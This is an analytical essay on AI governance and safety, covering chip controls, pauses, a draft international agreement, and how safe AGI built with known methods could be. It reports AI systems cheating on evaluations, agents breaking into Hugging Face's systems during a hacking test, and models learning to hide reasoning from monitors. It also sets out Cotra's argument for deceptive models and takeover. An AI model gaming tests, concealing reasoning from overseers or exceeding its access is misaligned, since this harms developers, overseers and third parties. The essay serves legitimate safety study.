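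## What chip controls and pauses could still achieve

Governments that want to slow or supervise AI have often tried to do it by controlling chips, because data and methods are easy to copy and hide. Chips are expensive, few factories can make them, and frontier training needs many thousands of them in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. But if the chips already installed are enough to train AGI, a limit on new ones comes too late to prevent it. A government's other options depend mostly on how many chips the training run needs.

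### Export limits, thresholds and monitoring

Export limits keep chips out of particular countries. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. These limits are probably one reason Chinese data centres are smaller than American ones. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. That is still equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, the site could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in under five months.

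Reporting thresholds apply to the training run rather than the chips. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The rule doesn't forbid such training, and it relies on developers to count their computation honestly.

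Monitoring would check what chips are being used for. Inspectors could visit data centres, or chips could carry tamper-resistant devices that show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. These devices are still at an early stage of development, and inspectors can't check chips they haven't found.

### How many chips AGI needs

If training AGI takes 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or a million H100-equivalents running for 90 days, a government could station inspectors at every site large enough to do it. Very few sites are that large, and five American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity. Export limits would keep most other countries from building a rival cluster for some years, but would not restrict the companies that already have one.

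If AGI takes 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3,200 H100s, costing roughly $100 million at 2025 prices, could train it in 90 days. The 30 million H100-equivalents installed by autumn 2026 would make more than 9,000 clusters of this size. Smugglers could supply enough chips for one, or a developer could rent them from several cloud companies under different names. Export limits would therefore have to be almost perfect to prevent this. Monitoring could still work, but only if inspectors found nearly all the chips sold over several years.

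Finally, AGI might need only a few machines. Steven Byrnes thinks that a single gaming computer could probably run a human-level AGI. Running at his upper bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a 30-year lifetime would take 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in about six months. Training AGI this way would require an undiscovered learning method, so it falls outside the scenario, but a policy meant to last for decades has to allow for it. Governments couldn't find every machine of that size, so they could only try to stop people from discovering or publishing the method.

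| Measure | Largest clusters | A few thousand chips | A few machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export limits | Delay countries without such clusters | Work only if almost nothing leaks | Fail |
| Reporting thresholds | Identify the developers | Work if set low enough and developers are honest | Fail |
| Monitoring data centres | Could prevent training | Could prevent it if inspectors find nearly all chips | Limits only the number of copies |
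| Halting chip production | Stops new clusters, but not existing ones | Limits only the number of copies | Limits only the number of copies |
| Limits on research | Keep the requirement from falling | Keep the requirement from falling | The main way left to prevent training |

Limiting the number of copies is useful even when a government can no longer prevent training. If each copy of Byrnes's AGI needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, then depending on utilisation, 16 H100s could run 16 to 64 copies, and a million H100s could run one to four million. Controlling the large data centres would therefore keep an illegal AGI from multiplying quickly, unless it broke into them. But even a few copies might do great harm, for instance by designing a dangerous virus.

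### How soon a threshold goes out of date

Better methods move a given capability from the first column of the table towards the last. If the training compute it needs falls by the same factor every year, the time until it fits under a threshold is

years = log(compute needed now ÷ threshold) ÷ log(yearly factor).

A training run that now takes 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP uses 300 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute needed for the same result falls threefold a year, the run will fit under the threshold in about 5.2 years (log(300) ÷ log(3)). If it falls tenfold a year, this will take about 2.5 years. Epoch AI's central estimate is about sixfold a year, which gives 3.2 years. The table also includes two lower thresholds that researchers have proposed for an international agreement.

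| Threshold (FLOP) | At 3-fold a year | At 6-fold a year | At 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 5.2 years | 3.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 10²⁴ | 7.3 years | 4.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 10²² | 11.5 years | 7.0 years | 5.5 years |

Something like this may already have happened with an existing capability. In data Epoch AI published in May 2026, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, scores 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Less than seven months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scores 148 and was trained with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 86 times less and below the EU's threshold.

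This pair exaggerates the general rate. The Grok 4 figure is speculative, and Grok 4 seems to have been trained inefficiently, since GPT-5 scored 150 a month later with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K2.5 also benefited from catch-up progress, which would not be available to the first AGI. Still, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP already misses some models that are about as capable as others well above it.

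Regulators can lower the threshold as methods improve, but they would then have to monitor more clusters. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, a run that needs 3,200 chips today would need 16 in less than five years. If it falls tenfold a year, that would take a little over two years. Universities and small companies own many clusters of 16 chips, and monitoring them all would intrude on much harmless work.

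### How quickly others catch up

Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. How long they take to match the best closed models is a rough guide to how long a capability stays with a few companies. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, open-weight models were four months behind on average, a gap of 8 points on its index.

The gap may be wider than that. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compares public benchmarks with private ones, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model for public tests. But part of the difference may come from how the models are tested, because many testers run open models through outside providers whose software sometimes has faults.

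Hacking ability has been measured separately. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short tasks it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and in simulated attacks on whole networks it matched one released seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026, for the newer GLM-5.3.

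A gap of a few months between models can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. This is compatible with the result from AISI, its British counterpart, because closed models had improved unusually fast that spring. AISI also warns that its result doesn't show whether open models will match those more recent improvements as quickly.

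If the same lag applied to AGI, others could download a comparable system within four to eight months of the first. It might soon run on ordinary equipment too, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. The lag would probably be longer if AGI needed the largest clusters, because few developers of open models have clusters that large. If a company kept its AGI for internal use instead of selling access, rivals would also find it harder to copy, because they could not train on the AGI's answers.

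The release of an open model can't be undone, and AISI points out that users can remove the model's safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. A government that wanted to contain AGI would therefore have to act before the first open release, but current policy focuses more on closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework, which reviews some closed models for cyber risk, did not appear to cover open ones.

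### Whether a pause would make later progress more abrupt

One objection to pausing AI is that chips would pile up in the meantime. If governments banned all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lifted the ban completely, developers could immediately train far larger models than before. Capabilities would rise steeply until they returned to their old trend. Safety researchers would have less time to study each new level of ability than if progress had been steady, and everyone else would have less time to adapt.

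The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. The table shows how much the effective compute available for training would grow during a five-year ban on large training runs if, each year, the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency kept growing threefold.

| What continues during the pause | Growth in available effective compute |
|---|---|
| Chip production and research | 29,000-fold |
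| Research only | 240-fold |
| Chip production only | 120-fold |
| Neither | None |

If a ban covered only training, AI could therefore advance very abruptly once it ended, while a pause that also covered chip production and research would leave little to catch up on. These rates are probably too high for a pause, because researchers couldn't test their ideas in large training runs and companies might buy fewer chips.

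AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) argues that a ban on better AI would also slow progress in chips by reducing demand for them, since AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only one for Google's TPUs. This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Developers use much of their capacity to serve existing models and could continue to do so during a pause, so demand for chips would fall but probably not collapse.

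AI Impacts also searched several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies for similar jumps, in which unusually fast growth followed an outside interruption. It found only one partial example. The land speed record stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958, and in 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. The record then rose very fast for two years, but didn't quite return to the pre-war trend before progress paused again.

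Alcohol is another test, because the United States banned it from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general kept improving. AI Impacts found no good data on production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

The results of this search make a full return to the old trend less likely, but they aren't strong evidence about AI. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts post objects that progress in most technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by computation, which gets cheaper with or without a pause. The record-breaking car fits this objection because its most important input improved during the interruption to meet demand from aircraft makers. Similarly, AI companies would still want chips to run existing models during a pause.

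AI Impacts also replies that governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974 American scientists suspended experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The suspension ended after a conference the next year, but strict guidelines replaced it. Investors and talented staff may also leave a field after a government closes it. But a country might withdraw from a ban on AI or break it in secret, and could then use all the accumulated chips with no guidelines to slow it down.

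Under the strict reading, an overhang already exists, so avoiding a pause wouldn't prevent one. Another five years of chip production would enlarge the overhang by allowing about 120 times as many copies to run. That growth is a reason to include chip production in a pause rather than to reject pausing.

### An agreement on chips and research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) set out the most detailed proposal for such a pause in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to prevent superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody can build it safely. They also want development to stop before AGI, because an AGI that could do AI research might quickly lead to superintelligence.

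The United States and China would lead the coalition. An American pause without China might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the two countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft has these main rules:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
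- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site.
- Governments locate existing chips, track new ones and check how their owners use them.
- Governments prohibit research that advances frontier AI or would make the agreement harder to verify.

The upper limit on training computation is a twentieth of what GPT-4 took and a 500th of the estimate for Grok 4. Scher and colleagues set it that low because nobody knows how much computation is dangerous, and because methods will have improved by the time an agreement takes effect. People could keep using existing models.

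The limit on unmonitored chips leaves some room for cheating. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would pass 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so a small group could secretly do a training run that needs approval. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take them five years. But the same chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a stolen model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. The draft would therefore work much better before anyone has trained AGI than afterwards. Scher and colleagues say that controlling the use of a dangerous model would take more invasive measures.

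A bigger weakness is that the large data centres would still exist. A government that abandoned the agreement and seized a million H100-equivalents could pass the upper limit in about 40 minutes and match Grok 4's training run in two weeks. Scher and colleagues also consider dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could still use today's AI, and they rely on other countries to detect a violation and respond. If existing chips are enough for AGI, that response might have to come within weeks.

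#### Why the agreement limits research

Chip limits alone would weaken every year as methods improved. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden advances, because regulators could anticipate a steady threefold gain but might get no warning of a large one. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little computation that the chip rules never applied to it.

Research is much harder to police than data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, on fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But researchers who wanted to check which ideas still work in large models would need more chips and be easier to detect.

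Inspectors could monitor researchers instead. Scher estimates that tens of thousands have the relevant skills. He lists 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, automated review of a company's code and permanent inspectors like those at American nuclear power stations. Some have never been seriously tested. For example, the treaty against chemical weapons lets member countries demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none has yet done so.

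Such a ban can be useful even if some people evade it. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, a 90% cut would stretch the 5.2 years in the earlier example to about 52. That is optimistic, since the remaining researchers might be unusually capable, and a secret government project might have plenty of staff and money. AI systems that do research would make the ban harder to enforce, because people can easily copy them and run the smaller ones on home computers. But closely monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring a person.

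The drawbacks would be serious even if everyone complied. People would give up the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments would gain new powers to watch researchers and companies. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think continuing the race could lead to human extinction. Someone who considers that very unlikely could reasonably support reporting rules and inspections but reject the ban on research.

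### What governments have agreed

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Governments have agreed to much less. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States and China would begin talks on superintelligence by November.

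The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. The article mentions no limit on chips, training or research. Bessent expected the countries to keep competing, and President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

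Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their proposed agreement in stages, starting with measures that build confidence and make each side's work more visible to the other. A warning channel and shared testing methods could serve as a first stage. These measures might give each government some notice that the other country was close to training AGI on the chips already installed, but they would not stop anyone from doing it.

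## Whether known methods make AGI easier to make safe

If no law stops a developer from training AGI on existing chips, safety depends on what the developer can do with the model itself. If known methods are enough, making AGI safe is easier in one way, because people working on safety know what kind of system to expect and can start with the models they already have. But they will also have fewer years to finish the work.

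### Planning for AGI from known methods

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developer intended. Paul Christiano had three reasons for working on the alignment of prosaic AGI, which is AGI built without new ideas about intelligence. People might build it, nobody would know how to align it, and building it wouldn't necessarily teach anyone how. A discovery about how intelligence works might also show people how to direct it, but a developer could reach AGI without such a discovery by enlarging a network that nobody understands.

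Christiano accepted that this work would matter less if AGI were built another way. Techniques designed for one kind of network might then be useless, though general lessons about supervising a system more able than its supervisors should still apply. His argument also doesn't require everybody to work on prosaic AGI, since different researchers can prepare for different possibilities.

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky proposed a similar approach to strategy, which he called nearcasting: answering questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world much like today's. Karnofsky imagined a company, Magma, that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year using methods like those of 2022. Magma would have 6 to 24 months to make the system safer before a competitor released something similar. These details make it possible to ask which tests Magma should run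 and when it should release the system.

Karnofsky thought nearcasting was most useful for the cases where people would have least time to think. If transformative AI comes soon, the world probably won't have changed much, so the assumption that it will be like today's will be roughly right. Repeating the exercise every few years would also show which advice stays the same. If the assumption fails, advice that depends on the details, such as how long Magma can wait, is the most likely to be wrong. Karnofsky himself expected the real transition to be more gradual than the assumption implies, because a world like today's with transformative AI a year away would have to change very suddenly.

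Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind base their safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, on the assumption that the current way of developing AI will remain the main one for the foreseeable future. They prepare for a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, a higher standard than AGI as defined here. Because they think such a system could plausibly exist by 2030, they concentrate on safeguards that a developer could quickly add to its current training process.

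Their plan has two lines of defence against a misaligned model. The first is to train the model well, using other AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. The second is meant to work even if the first fails. The developer treats the model like an employee who may be a spy, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

DeepMind's assumption is broader than the scenario. It covers any system that developers build by scaling up computation and data, using learning and search, and making the algorithms more efficient. A new network design as important as the transformer could fit that description, even though such a breakthrough would make the scenario false. The plan could therefore still apply in some cases where known methods are not enough.

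Shah and colleagues say that if the assumption failed because progress stalled, much of their research would become less relevant, but so would the dangers it addresses. If it failed because a different approach took over, they say many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to rethink their whole strategy.

Even if the assumption holds, the plan has a gap that could matter, because it leaves goal drift for later. A system that keeps learning after its release might revise its concepts so much that its goals change, and its safety training might then stop working. Shah and colleagues think that today's models learn too little from what they read in use, and that stronger learning may need significant changes in design. Yet continual learning is one of the main abilities that today's models may still need to become AGI. If developers achieved it through a refinement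 such as retraining a model every night, they could reach AGI by known methods and face a problem that the plan doesn't directly address. Shah and colleagues expect many of their techniques to extend to goal drift, but nobody can test that until such systems exist.

### Three advantages of today's models

The first advantage is that researchers can experiment on forerunners of AGI. Shah and colleagues rely on "approximate continuity", meaning that AI abilities don't jump when computation and research effort grow gradually. If that is right, a developer can test its safeguards on each generation of models, find the faults and prepare for the next few steps up in scale. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that safety work used to consist largely of theory and persuading people to care, but that the chance to experiment has created plenty of concrete work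 for people with almost any skill.

Steady progress on average doesn't rule out a sudden gain in one dangerous ability. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply within six months, and scaling laws don't predict when a model will become good at deceiving its supervisors. Developers also can't safely give a model a real chance to take power to see whether it does.

The second advantage comes from training on human writing. In Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who runs Convergent Research, argues that a model that learns to predict what people write also picks up a rough version of their values. He describes the result as "fairly close to something you can tweak to be honest and helpful and harmless". A system that learns only from reward has no such starting point. In OpenAI's early days, researchers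 trained agents to race boats in a video game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agents ignored the finish line and drove in circles, collecting points.

This advantage may shrink as reinforcement learning takes up more of a model's training. The more a developer rewards a model for results, the more the model's habits depend on what the reward measures rather than on the text it was first trained on. Nobody has published a measurement of how much reinforcement learning it takes to undo what a model learned from human writing.

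Safety might not require humanlike values. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives can be quite alien as long as they lead to safe behaviour whenever it has a real opportunity to go rogue. Developers could work towards this lower standard directly by training models to respect firm rules. But a model with long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its rules don't forbid.

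The third advantage is readable reasoning. Language models can do far more when they write out their reasoning, so a model would probably have to write down much of any complicated plan, where a person or another model could read it.

Developers can easily make a model's reasoning less readable by accident. If they penalise a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning as suspicious, the model may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of stopping it, so Shah and colleagues suggest that developers may want to keep the monitor out of training. In 2026 OpenAI reported that reasoning had become harder to monitor. Readability depends on how developers train the model, and a developer under competitive pressure may give it up for a model that thinks faster or costs less to run.

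### Cotra's argument that known methods lead to takeover

The best-known argument that known methods are dangerous is Cotra's. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) argues that a takeover by AI would be more likely than not under three assumptions. The first is that companies race to build the most powerful models they can. The second is that training on human feedback across many different tasks is enough to produce a model that can advance science by itself. The third is that companies take only basic safety measures, correcting the bad behaviour they notice. Cotra found the second assumption plausible, and adopted the other two to see what would happen if nobody took special precautions.

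From there the argument has six steps:

1. A developer trains a model to predict text and images, then rewards it for good results on a wide range of difficult tasks. The model becomes a capable and creative planner.
2. Such a model understands its own situation, including how people judge its work and what mistakes they make.
3. Because of those mistakes, deception sometimes earns more reward than honesty.
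4. Training therefore favours a model that tries to look good to its judges over one that is simply honest. Correcting the faults that people notice teaches it to avoid the faults they could notice.
5. After release, huge numbers of copies do research so quickly that people can no longer follow what they are doing.
6. Taking control then serves the copies better than obedience does, whether they are after reward or something else.

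#### Steps 1 to 3

The first step has held up fairly well. Models trained in roughly this way now complete software tasks that take people many hours, though they remain poor at research judgement. However, developers now rely less on human ratings and more on programs that check answers. This strengthens Cotra's argument, because she considered fully automated rewards more dangerous than human feedback.

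Good evidence supports the second and third steps. GPT-5.6 Sol could not have cheated as it did in METR's tests without some understanding of how its work would be graded.

In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated. According to METR, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

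#### Step 4

Cheating of this kind doesn't show that a model has adopted looking good as a general strategy. It may have learned separate tricks that work on tests, and be honest elsewhere. Cotra replies that if deception earns a higher score in even a few training situations, a model that looks for those situations will outscore an honest one. Even if a developer removed all such situations, the honest model would only match the other's score.

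Her reply assumes that training finds the strategy with the highest score, and some researchers doubt that. They think honesty may be a simpler habit to learn, so a model could settle into it early and stay there. Cotra calls it brittle to bet that training will be strong enough to produce a transformative model but weak enough to leave a less rewarding habit in place. Marblestone's point about human writing gives a reason to expect training to start near honesty, but it doesn't show that the model will remain there after long reinforcement learning.

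Experiments on today's models can't easily settle this, as Cotra predicted. Suppose a developer trains out one kind of bad behaviour after another and finds fewer each year. The developer would see this pattern whether the model had become honest or had learned what the developer checks for.

#### Steps 5 and 6

The fifth step hasn't happened yet, because people still direct research at AI companies. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI did not at first know what over a thousand of its own agents were doing, which is a small example of the same difficulty.

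The evidence is weakest for the last step. An agent that cares only about its score on the current test has no use for power after the test is over. The training Cotra describes is consistent with this, because it rewards the model only for what happens before each task ends. But an agent whose aims end with the task can still do harm. The July agents attacked another company for the sake of a test. As developers train models on tasks that last weeks, the models may also learn to plan further ahead.

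Cotra argues that a model with other motives would want control too. She compares its copies to advanced aliens living under the absolute control of people who can alter their minds. Such beings wouldn't need to be psychopaths to rebel. The comparison assumes that the copies have lasting interests of their own and would resent being altered. METR's description of the July incident doesn't show that today's models have such interests or would resent alteration.

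#### Racing and basic safety measures

Companies have been somewhat more careful than Cotra assumed. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it in internal tests. In Cotra's story, Magma would have penalised the behaviour until it disappeared from the tests and then released the model.

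The decision is good evidence that a leading company will give up a release when it sees a clear warning. It is weaker evidence that companies have stopped racing, since Epoch AI was already assessing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the end of the year. We also can't learn much from it about the danger that most worries Cotra, a model that would pass its tests, because GPT-6.1 Astra failed them.

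The steps in Cotra's argument about a model understanding and exploiting its training process therefore look stronger than they did in 2022, but the claim that the model would then seize control is still largely theoretical. Cotra's conclusion also assumed that developers would not use specific countermeasures, and companies have begun to use some. These may not be enough, and Shah and colleagues describe their own plan as a roadmap with many open problems.

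### Less time to prepare

If known methods are enough, researchers have little time to make AGI safe. On the trend reading, AGI would arrive by autumn 2031, less than five years away. On the strict reading, a developer could start training AGI now and finish within a year. If AGI needs a new idea, it might take decades or arrive just as soon.

A developer that reached AGI first could delay its release, but perhaps not for as long as Karnofsky's Magma could. If open-weight models stayed only months behind the best closed ones, others might release something comparable during a year-long delay.

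Extra years are useful only if people spend them on the right problem. Five years spent studying direct forerunners of AGI could be worth more than ten years of work on language models, which might contribute little to the safety of a system that learned in a completely different way. How much more depends on how well lessons transfer between generations of models, and therefore on whether DeepMind is right about continuity.

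#### Automating safety research

Companies hope to catch up on safety research by having AI do it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that automated researchers had reduced all ten of the alignment failures it tested them on. This is the best evidence so far that AI built with known methods can do some of the work needed to make such AI safe. But a reduction can be small, and people already knew how to measure these failures.

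This plan is harder to carry out for unknown failures than for known ones. *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes judging research by its content from judging it by the process that produced it. When an automated researcher claims to have fixed a known failure, people can check the content by repeating the test. When it claims that a new model has no hidden failures, there may be no such test, so people would have to trust the process, which includes the AI that did the work. This is a problem even if that AI isn't trying to deceive anyone.

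Of DeepMind's two lines of defence, alignment would help more with making later models safe. An aligned model would do its best to align the next one, so each generation could help make its successor safe. The second line, monitoring and restricted access, can stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but it can't make the model try hard at research, and subtle sabotage of new research would be hard to spot. A developer that relied mainly on monitoring would therefore get much less help from its AI when progress was fastest.

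Automation might not let safety research catch up with capabilities research. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up both at similar rates for now, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and building datasets. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* is more pessimistic. It argues that attempts to understand AI well enough to align it will also reveal ways to make it more capable, and that somebody nearby will use them, so alignment research will always lag behind.

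Companies could counter this by moving much of their AI labour to safety when progress speeds up, and several say they will. Wiblin noted in his introduction to an October 2025 interview with Cotra that none had committed to a particular share. Without a figure, outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its promise. The pressure to use every AI copy for capabilities would be strongest in a close race.

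### Would another kind of AI be more dangerous?

Marblestone thinks the world may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising language models before systems that learn everything from reward. He suspects that AI based more closely on the brain could be quite dangerous. Steven Byrnes, who expects AGI to be of this kind, shares the concern. Such a system would get its aims from a reward function instead of from imitating people, and he thinks nobody knows how to write a reward function that would make it care about people.

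The danger is greater if Byrnes is right that such an AGI could run on a gaming computer, because its inventor might start a vast number of copies before safety researchers had any weaker version to study.

Most people care about others to some extent, so a brain-like learning method doesn't have to produce a ruthless agent. But people are born with social drives, and researchers don't yet know enough about how the brain produces these drives to copy them. A developer in a hurry could build the learning system first and leave out the drives.

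Several companies are already working on alternatives to language models, and these alternatives differ in which of the three advantages they would keep. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence. He wants to build agents that learn from experience and play without imitating human data. They would lack the starting point that Marblestone values, and nothing in their training would lead them to reason in a human language. The systems that Yann LeCun favours plan with abstract summaries of the world, which people might find much harder to read than text.

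Neurosymbolic AI, which combines a language model with explicit concepts and rules, might do better. Transformer points out that people could follow how older rule-based programs reached their decisions, though those programs broke easily in situations their designers hadn't foreseen. A combined system whose decisions people could also follow might be easier to check than a language model alone, but this is still unproven because these systems are at an early stage.

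Nobody has compared the safety of these approaches in an experiment, since the most powerful alternatives don't exist. The comparison with language models is also becoming less clear. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had presumably learned from a vast amount of human writing, yet they pursued a test score in a way the test's designers never intended, much like the boats that circled for points. If developers keep increasing the share of reinforcement learning, a scaled-up language model may develop some of the faults that Marblestone and Byrnes expect in the alternatives.

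A language model could also help invent the AI that replaces it. Marblestone thinks this is possible because a model that does research might find a way to learn continually, even if scaling alone never provides one. He doubts that this will happen soon, while others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two. A developer with a safe first AGI could still lose that safety by letting it design a faster successor that had learned nothing from human writing and produced no reasoning that people could read.
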